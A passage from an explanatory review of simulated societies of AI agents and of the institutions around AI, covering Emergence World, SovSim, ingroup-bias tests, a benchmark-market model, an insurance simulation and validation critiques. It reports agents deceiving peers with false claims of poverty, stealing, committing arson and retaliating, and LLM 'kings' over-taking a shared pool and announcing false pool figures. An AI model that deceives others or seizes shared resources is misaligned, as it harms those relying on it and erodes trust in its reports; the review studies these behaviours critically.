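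- Individualised objectives: each agent pursues its own interests or its user's, even when they conflict with those of other agents or of the platform. A planner, a programmer and a reviewer that jointly write software have different jobs but no separate interests.
- Rules and governance: the agents share rules about what they may do, what they can see and what happens to rule-breakers. Agents that merely run into one another on the open internet have no such rules.
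- Autonomy: the agents make the decisions. Trading programs that carry out fixed strategies form, at most, a society of the firms that own them.
- Scale and complexity: many agents influence one another over a long time. Two or three agents haggling over a price are too few. A chatbot with a billion users doesn't qualify either, because its conversations have no effect on one another.

The number of agents matters because some behaviour appears only in groups. In one experiment that Lee and colleagues cite, populations of agents settled on shared conventions and developed a collective bias that the individual agents lacked.

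Lee and colleagues find that no existing system has all four properties. Smallville was small, and its characters had cooperative goals. AgentSociety had 10,000 agents, but its designers fixed the rules. Simulated markets give agents competing interests but often contain only two sellers. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, has many agents, but outsiders can't tell from the posts how much people are steering them.

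They also warn that the more complex a simulated society is, the harder it is to trace the cause of any particular behaviour. Two experiments from 2026 made opposite choices about complexity. One is a town in which almost anything can happen, and the other is a simple game with a single decision per turn.

Each has a forerunner from 2024. Project Sid, by the company Altera AI, put large populations of agents into the computer game Minecraft for four hours. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) reports that Project Sid's agents took on specialised roles, managed resources together and spread cultural norms, including religion. GovSim was a game in which agents shared a fishery, a pasture or an environment they could pollute. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) reports that only a small fraction of the models tested in GovSim kept the shared resource going, and that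 the others failed mostly because they did not reason about the long-term effects of what they took.

### Five towns of ten agents

The company Emergence AI built Emergence World to watch agents for weeks instead of minutes. Akkil and colleagues at the company set up five copies of a town with more than 40 locations and put ten agents in each. In four of the towns, a single model ran every agent (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5-mini), and the fifth town mixed all four models. The towns shared the same map, roles, rules and starting resources, and each run was set to last 15 days.

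On each turn, the program describes the agent's situation to the model, including the time and the agent's needs and relationships. The model then acts by choosing from more than 120 tools, for walking, sending messages, searching the internet, writing code and much else. Some tools work only in certain places, so agents must go to the town hall to vote and to the library to do research. The program enforces these limits whatever the agent decides.

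Each agent has three kinds of memory. The first is a timestamped record of events, much like Smallville's memory stream. The second is a diary in which the agent sums up its experiences. The third records its relationships, with a label and a level of trust for each acquaintance.

Agents constantly lose energy and die if they run out. Recharging costs compute credits, the town's currency. Each agent starts with three credits and can earn more by presenting recent achievements to the others, who vote on which agents deserve a grant. Agents can also give credits away or steal them.

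Any agent can propose a law. A proposal can amend the constitution, add a new tool, or create or remove an agent. It passes with 70% support, which in a town of ten means the proposer and six others, and the program then carries it out. The rules forbid theft, violence and arson, but the agents have tools for all three. Akkil and colleagues counted a crime whenever an agent used one of these tools successfully.

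The table gives the outcome in each town. The crime totals come from the company's web page, Emergence AI's *Emergence World*.

| Town | Alive at the end | Crimes | Voting | New articles in the constitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favour | 32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | A moderate number of votes, 55–85% in favour | 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 (all dead in about 4 days) | 183 | Few proposals, high approval | 0 |
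| GPT-5-mini | 0 (all dead within 7 days) | 2 | No votes | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | Many votes, approval near 55% | 15 |

More violence did not mean more deaths. No agents died in the Gemini town, which had the most crime, while the GPT-5-mini agents broke very few rules but died because they failed to do what they needed to survive. In the Grok town, the agent Blackbox punched Anchor within hours of the start, and Anchor immediately hit back. Just over an hour later, a third agent, Flora, threatened Anchor and stole its credits.

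The Claude town looks like a model community. It passed a dozen measures on the first day, including a tax on inactivity and a rule that public research claims must be testable. Akkil and colleagues regard approval above 85% as a sign of rubber-stamping, and the town's approval rate was 98%. But a proposal passed automatically once it had six votes besides the proposer's, and the agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, an average of 5.7 per proposal. Voting may often have ended before the agents who disagreed had voted, so the approval rate is weak evidence that nobody objected.

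The Claude town also had the most confirmed lies. Typically, an agent told several others that it had no credits and would shut down unless they sent one, when the town's accounts showed that it had credits to spend. Akkil and colleagues used a language model to flag possible deceptions and checked each against the accounts and other records. They confirmed 18 false claims of poverty in the Claude town, seven in the mixed town, four in the Grok town and three in the Gemini town. These counts treat one lie sent to five agents as five lies, and all 29 messages flagged in the Claude town came from about six episodes. The Grok agents also had only about four days to lie, so their daily rate was close to that of the Claude agents. A safety test that counted only punches, thefts and fires would have missed these lies and found nothing wrong in the Claude town.

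These figures come from one run per town. Akkil and colleagues ran each set-up "several times", without saying how many, and chose a representative run to report. They say that the broad outcome was the same each time but the numbers varied, and they make no statistical claims. If the outcomes did repeat, a difference between no crimes and hundreds is very unlikely to be due to chance, though the difference between 352 and 683 could be.

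The crime counts also depend on how the instructions present crime. Every agent has a need called influence. The instructions list punching and intimidation among the ways to restore it, along with writing blog posts and getting laws passed, and then state that violence is criminal. The arson tool's description labels arson an extreme crime, to be used "only if your character is driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". A model that treats the town as a role-playing game could interpret that as an invitation. The comparison between models is fair because they all received the same text, but the totals are weak evidence of how often agents would break rules in a job without such an invitation.

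Akkil and colleagues also suggest that operators might be able to predict how a society of agents will turn out, because crime in the five towns had diverged within the first week. Two of the towns were dead by then or soon afterwards. Five runs cannot establish whether early records can predict the fate of a new town, because testing a prediction requires runs that were not used to form it.

### Agents in mixed company

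The mixed town is the part of the study that bears most directly on structural risk. Akkil and colleagues claim that agents behaved differently there than among copies of themselves, a change they call normative drift. In their view, how well an agent behaves depends partly on the norms of the agents around it, so a model that passes every test alone may still behave badly in a group. They compare the share of each model's actions that broke the rules in the two settings:

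| Model | Among its own kind | In the mixed town |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0.04% |

Emergence AI says the Claude figure suggests that a safe agent can "learn" unsafe norms from its peers. This interpretation rests on three actions by one agent, Kade. Flora, which ran on Gemini in this town, had burned down Kade's home twice and the library twice. On the tenth day, Kade threatened Flora and then stole from it twice. Kade took 4,122 actions in the mixed town and committed no other violations.

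In the Claude-only town, Kade took 1,826 actions and broke no rules. At its rate in the mixed town, Kade would be expected to commit 1.3 violations in that many actions, and would commit none about a quarter of the time if violations occurred independently. Kade's record alone is therefore weak evidence of a change. The sequence of events is stronger evidence, since Kade's violations followed the fires and targeted the arsonist. But that looks like retaliation, which doesn't require new norms. Nobody in the Claude-only town burned down a house, so the study can't show whether Kade would have reacted the same way to an arsonist that ran on Claude.

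The Claude agents changed in the other direction on honesty. None of the 12 confirmed deceptions in the mixed town came from them, and ten came from Gemini agents. But that town had only two Claude agents, so a few fewer deceptions would be expected from them anyway.

The Grok agents' rate fell much more, from 4.6% to 0.4%. Akkil and colleagues suggest that better-behaved neighbours restrained them. But Grok agents filled all ten roles in the Grok-only town, and only those of scientist, capability architect and intelligence specialist in the mixed town. Some of the other roles encourage trouble. The conflict mediator's instructions, for example, are to "manufacture productive conflict" and to raise the stakes by means that include physical confrontations, and a Gemini agent had that role in the mixed town. The Grok agents' lower rate could therefore come from their neighbours, their roles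 or both.

Role alone doesn't explain the mixed town either. The conflict mediator committed only three violations there, while two other Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the 237 violations that the paper attributes to individual agents. Researchers would have to rotate the models through the roles and repeat each arrangement many times to separate the explanations. They could also put a scripted arsonist into a town of Claude agents, which the platform already allows.

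Crime in the mixed town rose quickly and then levelled off, and Akkil and colleagues consider whether the agents had developed some restraint. According to the web page, crime levelled off when seven of the ten agents died, which is a simpler explanation. The two accounts also differ on some facts. The web page counts 352 crimes in this town, while the paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237. The Claude town had the most voting according to the web page, but the mixed town did according to the paper. The paper also attributes 56 fires to Flora in one place and 28 in another.

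Akkil and colleagues' practical advice still holds despite these caveats. They recommend testing agents alongside the kinds of agents they will interact with in use. If Kade was only retaliating, a test in which no other agent did harm would have missed that behaviour. They also advise developers to block dangerous actions in software instead of relying on instructions, because an agent without a working arson tool can't burn down a library, however other agents behave.

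### One agent with power over the rest

Borah's simulation, SovSim, leaves out nearly all of this richness. Four agents, all played by the same language model, share a pool of money. In each of up to twelve rounds, every agent decides only how much to take. Because the setup is so simple, Borah can change one rule and attribute the change in outcome to it.

The pool starts at $120, and agents take money in steps of $3, normally up to $30 per round. An agent earns

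payoff = (amount it takes) / 3 + (amount left in the pool) / 4

An agent that takes $3 therefore gains $1 but loses 75 cents from its share of what remains. It gains 25 cents overall, and the other three lose 75 cents each. If nobody takes anything, each agent earns $30 in that round. If all four take the maximum of $30, the pool is empty and each earns $10.

After each round, whatever is left doubles, up to a limit of $120. If a group takes no more than $60 from a full pool, the pool will be full again in the next round. If less than $12 remains, the pool collapses and the game ends.

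Borah compared a game among equals with three versions in which one agent has more power. The survival rate is the share of five runs in which the pool lasts all twelve rounds.

| Version | What the powerful agent can do | Average fall in survival rate compared with equals |
|---|---|---|
| Boss | Moves last, after seeing what the others took, with the same $30 limit | 34.5% |
| King | Moves last and can take everything that is left | 72.7% |
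| King who reports the pool | Also tells the others how much the pool holds, truthfully or not | 87.3% |

Survival fell by an average of 64.9% across the three versions and eleven models. When all the agents were equals, ten of the eleven models had sustained the pool in every run, so most of the drop came from adding a powerful agent.

Individual models differed widely from the average. With a king, GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Flash still survived every run, DeepSeek-V3.2 survived three of five and o3 two of five, while the other seven never lasted twelve rounds. Borah mostly ran the models at a setting that makes them give nearly the same answer each time. For several models the five runs ended identically, so they are hardly more informative than one. Tests of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini at more variable settings gave similar results, although GPT-4o then lost one king game in five.

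Poor reasoning does not explain most of the collapses. In a separate quiz, six of the models chose between taking the maximum at once and a sustainable strategy that would pay more over several rounds, and each chose the sustainable one at least 92% of the time. GPT-4o-mini also picked a sustainable amount every time it was asked to. Yet as king, it took 96% of what the others had left, and the pool collapsed in the first round. Its groups earned $42 in total on average, compared with $953 for GPT-4o's, so taking that much was also a poor way to make money. GovSim's failures came mostly from poor long-term reasoning, whereas here a model could answer the question correctly and still not act on its answer.

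Language models are trained on many stories about greedy kings, and a model assigned the role of king might copy that behavior. Borah checked this by replacing "king" and "peasant" with neutral labels such as "Agent D" and "Agent A". GPT-4o-mini still ruined the pool in all five runs, and GPT-4o still preserved it in all five. The two models are therefore unlikely to have been copying these stories, though Borah didn't repeat the check with the other nine.

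Lying is harder to interpret because the instructions came close to suggesting it. They told the king that its announcement "does not need to match the true pool value" and asked it to explain its strategy. Six models reported a false figure for the pool in 108 of 115 rounds. Being able to lie increased the king's share. An honest king's power had already shortened the life of the pool, and the ability to lie did not shorten it significantly further.

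The contrast between boss and king is the most useful result for people designing rules for agents. GPT-5 kept the pool alive for all twelve rounds as a boss but for only 3.8 on average as a king. Across six models, the pool lasted 8.2 rounds under a boss and 4.5 under a king. The model, payoffs and order of play were the same, and only the limit on what the powerful agent could take differed.

### The human experiment behind SovSim

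SovSim follows a laboratory experiment from 2011. *Bosses and Kings* (Cox, Ostrom and Walker, 2011) put people into groups of four and gave some groups a boss or a king. SovSim takes its $120 pool, payoffs and $30 limit from that experiment. The experiment also included matching games in which players began with private money and could contribute it to a common fund, to see whether people treat shared property differently from their own. Elinor Ostrom was known for showing that communities can often manage shared resources by themselves.

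According to Borah, the human kings took $18.16 on average from the shared pool. As king in the first round of SovSim, GPT-4o took $17.40, o3 $12.60, GPT-5 $25.80 and GPT-4o-mini $72.60. Borah concludes that GPT-4o is closest to people.

This comparison overstates GPT-4o's restraint relative to people's, because Cox and colleagues had each group play only once. Human kings showed restraint even though they gained nothing from it later, while a SovSim king in its first round had eleven more rounds to protect. SovSim's last round is the closest match to the human game, because no rounds follow it. GPT-4o held back only while it could still benefit later. As king, it took about $15 in the second-to-last round and about $75 in the last, explaining that it no longer needed to consider sustainability.

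The human experiment also can't show whether people would have made the pool last longer than the models did, because it had no second round. The 64.9% fall is therefore a result about language models under these rules, with no human figure for comparison. That matters little to someone worried about AI agents in positions of power. A more serious limitation is that all the agents in a SovSim group run on the same model, whereas in practice agents from different companies are likely to meet. The agents also can't talk to one another, punish a greedy king or remove it, and real communities rely on such means to protect what they share.

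### When people are the other group

Simulated societies of agents will also have to include people, and agents may treat people differently from other agents. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, tested agents for a bias that psychologists have long known in people, who tend to favour their own group even when an experimenter has formed the groups at random. They split 64 agents into two groups with no meaningful difference between them. An agent then shared out points between two others by choosing one of 13 options, ordered so that each step in one direction gave more to one recipient and less to the other.

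An unbiased agent should choose near the middle. When only one of the two recipients belonged to the agent's own group, the agents' choices shifted towards their own group. The shift was statistically significant under three sets of payoffs, including one in which the other group lost twice as much as the agent's own group gained and another in which it lost half as much.

When Wang and colleagues told the agents that the other group was entirely human, the bias disappeared. They suggest that the models picked up the habit of favouring their own side from human writing, along with a separate norm of treating people fairly, which takes effect only when an agent believes it is dealing with a person. They also report that the bias can return when agents are unsure whether the others are human.

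No people took part, so "human" was only a word in the agents' instructions. The recipients did nothing either, so the study is more about how a model responds to a description of a society than about a society itself. The result still matters for larger simulations that mix AI agents with simulated citizens, because an agent may treat a citizen well only while its instructions clearly identify the citizen as human. Agents in actual use often have to guess whether an email or website order comes from a person or another agent.

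## The case for simulating the institutions that shape AI

Companies, regulators and investors also affect what AI does to a society, and some researchers simulate these institutions instead of individual people or AI assistants. These researchers tend to claim less for their results. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, built a simulated market for AI models to find hypotheses that others could test on real data. They don't expect it to predict real markets, and they aim to get only the direction of an effect right, not its size.

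Their model is a hybrid simulation, in which fixed rules run the environment and language models make only selected decisions. A language model may choose how much a company spends on safety, but a formula determines how much safer the company's products become. Concordia could leave that step to its game master. Using fixed rules lets researchers trace a result to particular ones.

### A simulated market for AI models

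Customers, investors and regulators can't observe an AI model's abilities directly, so they rely on its scores on standard tests called benchmarks. Companies therefore have a reason to develop whatever the benchmarks reward, even if their customers need something else.

| Actor | Number | What it does each month | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Providers (companies that develop AI models) | 6 | Divide their budgets among research, safety and product, and choose which benchmarks to prioritise | Language model |
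| Evaluator | 1 | Scores the providers, publishes a leaderboard and sometimes adds a benchmark | Rules |
| Media outlet | 1 | Reports on scores and incidents | Rules |
| Consumer segments | 51 | Stay with a provider or switch | Rules |
| Regulator | 1 | Does nothing or takes one of six measures, from asking for voluntary commitments to an emergency investigation | Language model |
| Funders | 4 types | Divide their capital among the providers | Language model |

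The consumer segments combine 17 kinds of use, such as healthcare and software development, with different degrees of trust in leaderboards and willingness to switch. They are the only large human population in the model. Rules determine their behaviour, so the results depend on whether those rules are reasonable rather than on whether a language model can imitate people.

The simulation gives each provider a number between 0 and 1 for each of six abilities: reasoning, coding, knowledge, safety, communication and agentic work (using tools to complete tasks with many steps). Each benchmark has weights that determine how much each ability counts towards the score. The Clinical Reasoning benchmark, for example, gives knowledge a weight of 0.65 and reasoning 0.20. The simulation starts with four benchmarks and ends with 13.

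A run lasts 40 months, and events in each month follow a fixed order:

1. The providers make their plans using the previous month's public information, and the program updates their abilities. It averages each provider's last three budgets, since a company can't change direction overnight.
2. The evaluator scores every provider and publishes the leaderboard.
3. The program updates each provider's estimate of what each benchmark rewards. If a provider scored higher than it expected, the estimate shifts towards the abilities in which that provider is strongest.
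4. The program draws incidents at random, such as security breaches, and the media outlet reports on them. Providers that spend a larger share on safety have fewer.
5. The consumers respond first, then the regulator, then the funders. New funding and regulatory measures reach the providers at the start of the next month.

Every actor can see the scores, the leaderboard and the market shares, and each also has private information about its own plans and beliefs. Only the program has access to the providers' true abilities, the benchmark weights and the consumers' true satisfaction, and it never includes them in a language model's instructions. A provider starts with a rough idea of what a benchmark tests and has to learn the rest from the scores.

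The providers' instructions also have no section on what the regulator has done. If the regulator orders an audit, a provider's research becomes less productive for three months, but nobody tells the provider why. This version of the model is therefore poorly suited to studying how companies respond to regulation.

### How scores and satisfaction come apart

A new measurement of a provider's score is

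measured score = sum of (ability × benchmark weight) + random noise

and the noise is smaller when the benchmark has more questions. The evaluator publishes the highest measurement so far:

published score = the larger of the previous published score and the new measurement

A lucky result therefore stays on the leaderboard and an unlucky one never appears, which pushes scores up slightly. Consumers judge a provider by the abilities they need:

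satisfaction = sum of (ability × consumer's need for it)

gap = published score − satisfaction

Dave and colleagues calculate the gap using average satisfaction across consumer segments, counting a segment more if it is large or if its needs resemble the benchmark's weights. A positive gap means that benchmark scores overstate consumer satisfaction.

Suppose there are only two skills and no noise. A provider has abilities of 0.9 and 0.5. The benchmark gives the skills weights of 0.8 and 0.2, while consumers need them in proportions of 0.4 and 0.6. The table shows what happens if the provider improves one skill by 0.05.

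| Provider's abilities | Score | Satisfaction | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 and 0.50 | 0.72 + 0.10 = 0.82 | 0.36 + 0.30 = 0.66 | 0.16 |
| 0.95 and 0.50 | 0.76 + 0.10 = 0.86 | 0.38 + 0.30 = 0.68 | 0.18 |
| 0.90 and 0.55 | 0.72 + 0.11 = 0.83 | 0.36 + 0.33 = 0.69 | 0.14 |

Consumers benefit if the provider invests in either skill, but they benefit more from the second. Investing in the first raises the score four times as much, so a provider that follows the leaderboard will choose the first and widen the gap, even if it doesn't cheat or know that the gap exists.

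The full model has the same kind of mismatch. On average, its 13 benchmarks give reasoning a weight of 0.26, while consumers' need for it starts at 0.18. Safety has an average weight of 0.15, but consumers' need for it reaches 0.22 by the end of a run. Dave and colleagues assigned the benchmark weights themselves. They also fixed the rule for dividing a provider's research among the six abilities, in which the benchmarks count for 80% and consumers' needs for 20%. The language models can't change those percentages, so the simulation shows what follows if companies chase benchmark scores, but not whether they would choose to.

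### Keeping test questions private

Evaluators often keep some questions secret so that companies can't train their models on them, which should bring scores closer to what consumers experience. Dave and colleagues tested this by comparing a market where every benchmark was public with one where every benchmark was private.

In their model, a private benchmark rewards a slightly different mix of abilities from the one its public description suggests. This single difference represents several real effects, including models memorising public questions. The evaluator publishes private scores only every three months.

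The two-skill provider shows how keeping benchmark questions private can narrow or widen the gap between score and satisfaction, even when the provider doesn't change. If the private questions have weights of 0.6 and 0.4 instead of 0.8 and 0.2, the provider's score falls from 0.82 to 0.74 and the gap halves to 0.08. If a benchmark instead favors the provider's weaker skill, with weights of 0.2 and 0.8, and consumers need the skills in proportions of 0.1 and 0.9, the score is 0.58, satisfaction is 0.54 and the gap is 0.04. Private questions with weights of 0.4 and 0.6 would then raise the score to 0.66 and triple the gap to 0.12.

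Both effects appeared in the full simulation. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 making the decisions, private questions shrank the absolute gap on ten of the 13 benchmarks and widened it on three: Instruction Following, Clinical Reasoning and Legal Reasoning. Dave and colleagues ran each arrangement ten times with different random seeds, the numbers that determine a run's chance events, and the gap shrank and widened on the same benchmarks every time. For Clinical Reasoning, the private questions gave less credit for knowledge and more for reasoning, in which the providers had become stronger.

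When the team rescored partly private benchmarks with their public weights, the gap changed by about 0.014 per benchmark, a small amount compared with providers' typical final scores of about 0.7. In the nine runs of each arrangement that the team reports in most detail (three each with Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5), the mean gap was 0.024 with public benchmarks and 0.026 with private ones. Overstatement on one benchmark can cancel understatement on another in these averages, so they can stay level while individual gaps shrink.

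Several checks support the explanation. When private benchmarks kept their public weights and differed only in how the evaluator reported scores, each benchmark's gap widened in 40% to 70% of runs, close to the 50% expected by chance. The team also scored the providers' final abilities from the rule-based runs under both sets of weights. This reproduced the direction of the change on all 13 benchmarks and accounted for at least 93% of its size. Secrecy had mostly changed how the providers' abilities were scored and had barely altered the abilities themselves.

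One could therefore calculate most of the result from the providers' final abilities, without simulating a market. The same calculation with their starting abilities gets the direction wrong on three benchmarks. The market matters here because it makes the providers better at some things than others.

Which benchmarks get worse also depends on choices the researchers made. When they added a test of expert knowledge at the start, Clinical Reasoning and Legal Reasoning never got worse in the rule-based runs. Counting only consumers with a strong need for safety reverses the result for four of the 13 benchmarks. Dave and colleagues rate twelve assumptions behind the result, but they fitted only one, the three-month delay in reporting private scores, to outside data. The finding is still useful as a warning. Before making a benchmark private, evaluators could check whether the secret questions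 reward skills in which AI models are already strong.

### What the language models add

Dave and colleagues also ran the whole market without language models, using simple rules to make the providers' decisions, such as moving money from research to safety after an incident. They did this partly to save money. A run with Sonnet takes about an hour and costs one or two dollars, and a rule-based run is roughly a thousand times cheaper, so the team could afford 50 runs of each arrangement. They also wanted to find out whether a result came from the structure of the market or from some quirk of a language model.

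The versions with language-model and rule-based providers agreed on the direction of the change for 12 of the 13 benchmarks. In the exception, the gap hardly changed in either version. Providers run by Sonnet and Opus mentioned private benchmarks or the reporting delay in about 32% of their monthly plans, and those run by GPT-5.5 did so in about 14%, often to explain why scores had not moved. The outcome was nearly the same with the rule-based providers, which could not distinguish private benchmarks from public ones.

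This agreement makes the finding more credible, but it also means the language models were less necessary. Using language models didn't make the market less predictable either. A statistical model that used only the starting conditions explained 97.4% of the variation in how the gap changed when language models made the decisions, and 88.0% when rules did. Much of that accuracy comes from weights that are the same in every run, but it gives no sign that the language models' strategies led to unexpected market outcomes.

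Language models might add more when simulating responses to events that nobody wrote a rule for. Dave and colleagues tested this by announcing, in month 25, that a provider with openly available models had caught up with its rivals at a tenth of the cost. The other providers repeated the announcement's wording in their plans, but their budget changes were inconsistent. In one run, four of the five raised research's share of their budgets by 3 to 9 percentage points. In three repeats, the changes ranged from a fall of 8 points to a rise of 4. A rule-based provider would have missed the announcement, but these responses are too erratic to support a hypothesis about what companies would do.

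Chance incidents affected the market far more than secrecy did. Across 50 runs with Sonnet, the provider Orion Labs finished with anywhere from 7% to 81% of the market, depending largely on when it had its first critical incident. When the researchers removed incidents, Orion finished with 78% to 82% in all four runs. This suggests that visible failures might keep one company from dominating, though the researchers set how strongly consumers react to a failure.

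### Insurance against AI failures

The language models made a larger difference in a simulation of firms that use AI. Yuan, Wei and colleagues (2026) asked in *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* whether more firms would adopt AI if they could insure against its mistakes. In their simulation, 300 firms can buy AI services from four vendors over 300 days. A small open model, Qwen3-8B, decides for each firm whether to adopt AI, renew a contract or seek insurance, and bargains over prices. Code calculates the insurers' quotes, pays claims and declares a firm bankrupt when its cash falls below zero.

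The failures came from an actual AI agent that carried out 68,058 office tasks, such as cleaning up files and updating records, in a closed test environment. A program checked its work for errors, and the researchers chose the formula that converted those errors into financial losses.

Yuan and colleagues ran three pairs of simulations. Within each pair, the firms and the AI agent's errors were the same, but only one market offered insurance. They also ran the insured market with rules instead of the language model. The table gives the averages.

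| Result after 300 days | Language model, no insurance | Language model, insurance | Rules, insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI | 74.97% | 84.38% | 75.84% |
| Firms with insurance | 0% | 82.14% | 41.42% |
| Bankruptcies among 300 firms | 4.33 | 1.33 | 4.67 |

Insurance raised adoption in every pair, by between 5.9 and 13.4 percentage points. It also raised adoption in 14 further comparisons, where the team changed one setting at a time, such as the price of insurance or the severity of losses. All 14 used the same random seed, so they don't test how much the result depends on chance.

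Some of this effect is written into the rules. The language model scores its readiness to adopt AI, and the firm can adopt only if the score passes a threshold set by a formula. The model is given this threshold before it answers. The formula lowers the threshold slightly when insurance is available. It also treats adoption by neighbouring firms as a reason to adopt, but counts only 80% of that adoption when there is no insurance market. Past losses and panic raise the threshold, and insurance payments reduce both the losses and the panic. Yuan and colleagues therefore assumed that insurance makes firms more willing to use AI, and the simulation shows how large the effect becomes when these assumptions combine.

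The rule-based firms bought about half as much insurance as the language-model firms that were offered it, and went bankrupt about as often as the language-model firms that had none. Replacing the language model with rules therefore changed the bankruptcy rate about as much as removing insurance did. Neither version is clearly more realistic, because the researchers chose the rules' cutoff for buying insurance and had no real purchase rate to compare either version with. All the rule-based runs included insurance, so they can't show whether it would raise adoption among rule-based firms.

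The simulation also leaves out ways insurance could fail. Insured firms might take less care, and the firms most likely to have accidents might be the most eager to buy insurance. A fault in one vendor's model could also harm all its customers on the same day. Yuan and colleagues suggest testing this last problem in future work. It matters most for structural risk, since insurers that can pay for scattered accidents might not survive many large claims at once.

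### Adding one rule at a time

When firms respond to losses, neighbours, prices and panic at once, it is hard to tell which produced a result. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) proposes adding a single behavioural rule and measuring what changes.

They first build a baseline world and adjust it until the relevant behaviour can occur. If no family ever moves, for instance, the world is useless for studying segregation. They then fix the world, write the proposed rule as one sentence and predict its effect before testing it. Next, they add the sentence to every agent's description and compare the result with a run that has the same language model, background text and starting conditions but lacks the sentence:

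effect of the rule = average of (outcome with the sentence − outcome without it)

They repeat this with several language models and several wordings of the sentence. Finally, they read the records to check whether the agents behaved as the explanation requires.

One of their simulated worlds concerns residential segregation, as Schelling's model did. It is a mid-twentieth-century American block with 32 homes and a population that is 30% Black at the start. In the baseline, 5.8% of white households and 3.4% of Black households left in each half-year, a difference of 2.4 percentage points. The difference rose to 6.0 points when the researchers told every family that it would rather not live where most neighbours were of another kind. It fell to 0.7 points when families wanted their children to grow up among different kinds of people. Each figure is an average over 12 pairs of runs.

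Schelling's pieces followed a numerical rule exactly, whereas a language model has to interpret a sentence. Black households were the minority at the start, so on a literal reading of the sentence they had more reason to leave, yet departures rose much more among white households. Newcomers arrived in equal numbers from both groups, so white families may have become the minority later in some runs. The language model may also have drawn on what it had read about white families leaving American neighbourhoods, a history that was not written into the experiment.

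Wording also affected the results. In a game where four players decide how much to put into a shared fund, Liu and colleagues tested five rules across 268 combinations of model and wording. They wrote one rule, a dislike of ending up with less than others, in 26 ways that were meant to be equivalent, but half raised contributions and half lowered them. Another rule, to contribute what one expects others to contribute, made players contribute in 12 percentage points more of their decisions. That effect fell to about 4 points when the researchers moved the rule from the end of a player's description to near the beginning. Researchers who test only one wording in one position could easily mistake an effect of the prompt for a social mechanism.

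Across the four worlds, 12 of the 23 rules clearly changed the outcome in the predicted direction, but the explanation behind a rule could still be wrong. In one world, 16 players changed groups after every round and saw what their previous group had contributed. A rule telling them to do what people around them were doing raised contributions by 1.76 credits out of 20, as one would expect if generosity spreads from person to person. But contributions were already higher in the first round, before anyone had seen what others gave. The rule's wording had itself made the players more generous, so the result doesn't show that generosity spread.

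None of these worlds contains a company or a regulator, but researchers could also use the method to simulate the market for AI models. To study a race between providers, they could add a sentence that tells each one to cut safety spending when a rival overtakes it. A drop in safety spending across the market would confirm a race only if providers made the cuts after falling behind, and did so under different wordings of the sentence.

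## The case that these simulations are not yet evidence about society

Liu and colleagues tried 26 versions of one rule and discovered that the wording could reverse an effect. Few researchers who simulate societies test their results so thoroughly. *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviews how researchers do test them and concludes that language models may have made the old problems of agent-based modelling worse. Larooij and Törnberg use the method themselves, and built the simulated social network on which they tried six remedies.

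### How researchers checked 35 simulations

In March 2025 Larooij and Törnberg searched a database of academic papers, found 209, and then followed up reference lists. They kept 35 papers that aim to reproduce human social behaviour using several language-model agents that influence one another, including the papers on Smallville, OASIS and Project Sid. The 35 don't include the work by Park and colleagues on agents built from interviews, because those agents don't interact with one another.

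Under the review's standard, validating a simulation requires evidence about the specific mechanism or outcome it models, data from real people, and results from more than one run.

Fifteen of the 35 papers relied entirely on subjective checks, and 22 relied mainly on them. In 12 papers, a main check was whether the agents seemed plausible to the researchers, to online workers or to another language model. In 14, it was whether the results resembled a well-known social pattern, such as the formation of echo chambers, and in 12 it was a comparison with data from people. A few papers had two main checks. Most papers reported a single run. Larooij and Törnberg still see some progress, because about half the papers made some objective comparison with outside data, while older agent-based models often had only informal arguments that they were plausible.

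Plausibility is weak evidence partly because people are poor judges of it. Readers struggle to tell a model's text from a person's, even though statistical comparisons show that the model's text is longer, politer and more articulate. Using a language model as the judge is circular. Even a perfect imitation of style would often not be enough. Studying how a feed algorithm affects a social network requires agents that share posts, respond to what they see and form ties as people do, and an agent that writes convincing posts may not do these things.

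When a simulation reproduces a known pattern, the pattern may come from the language model's training data instead of the agents' interactions. Models are trained on research about echo chambers, for example, so they may repeat its published findings. Larooij and Törnberg's own simulated network is open to this objection, since the three patterns it produced were already known from real platforms.

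### What language models add and what they take away

Larooij and Törnberg describe two ways to learn about society from an agent-based model. Researchers can fit the model closely to data, or they can keep it so simple that anyone can see why a pattern forms, as Schelling did. Both are harder to do when the agents are language models.

A researcher can change the threshold in Schelling's model from a third to a half and see how the result changes. But a language model's choices depend on billions of parameters, and nobody can identify the rule that made an agent move house. The model may also portray a group through stereotypes from its training text. Nearly all the studies in the review used a general-purpose model without further training and adjusted only its instructions, mostly to make the agents more believable. Because the same input can produce different outputs, a single run may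 not be typical.

Repeated runs would deal with the randomness, but they cost money. Larooij and Törnberg estimate the cost of a simulation in which 100 agents each have ten interactions in each of 100 steps. Each run takes 100,000 model calls, which cost about $100 with GPT-4.1 at June 2025 prices. Testing every combination of ten values for each of two settings, with ten repeats, takes 1,000 runs. They estimate the total at half a million dollars, but their own figures give $100,000, or $5,000 with the cheapest model they considered. That is a lot for many university departments, but it doesn't justify stopping at one run.

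Language-model agents remember, argue and tell stories, which social scientists had long missed in models built from simple rules. Larooij and Törnberg accept that this is a real gain, but they worry that it makes a simulation more persuasive without making it easier to check. They also worry that the model may behave erratically in situations unlike anything in its training data, which are often the situations researchers want to simulate.

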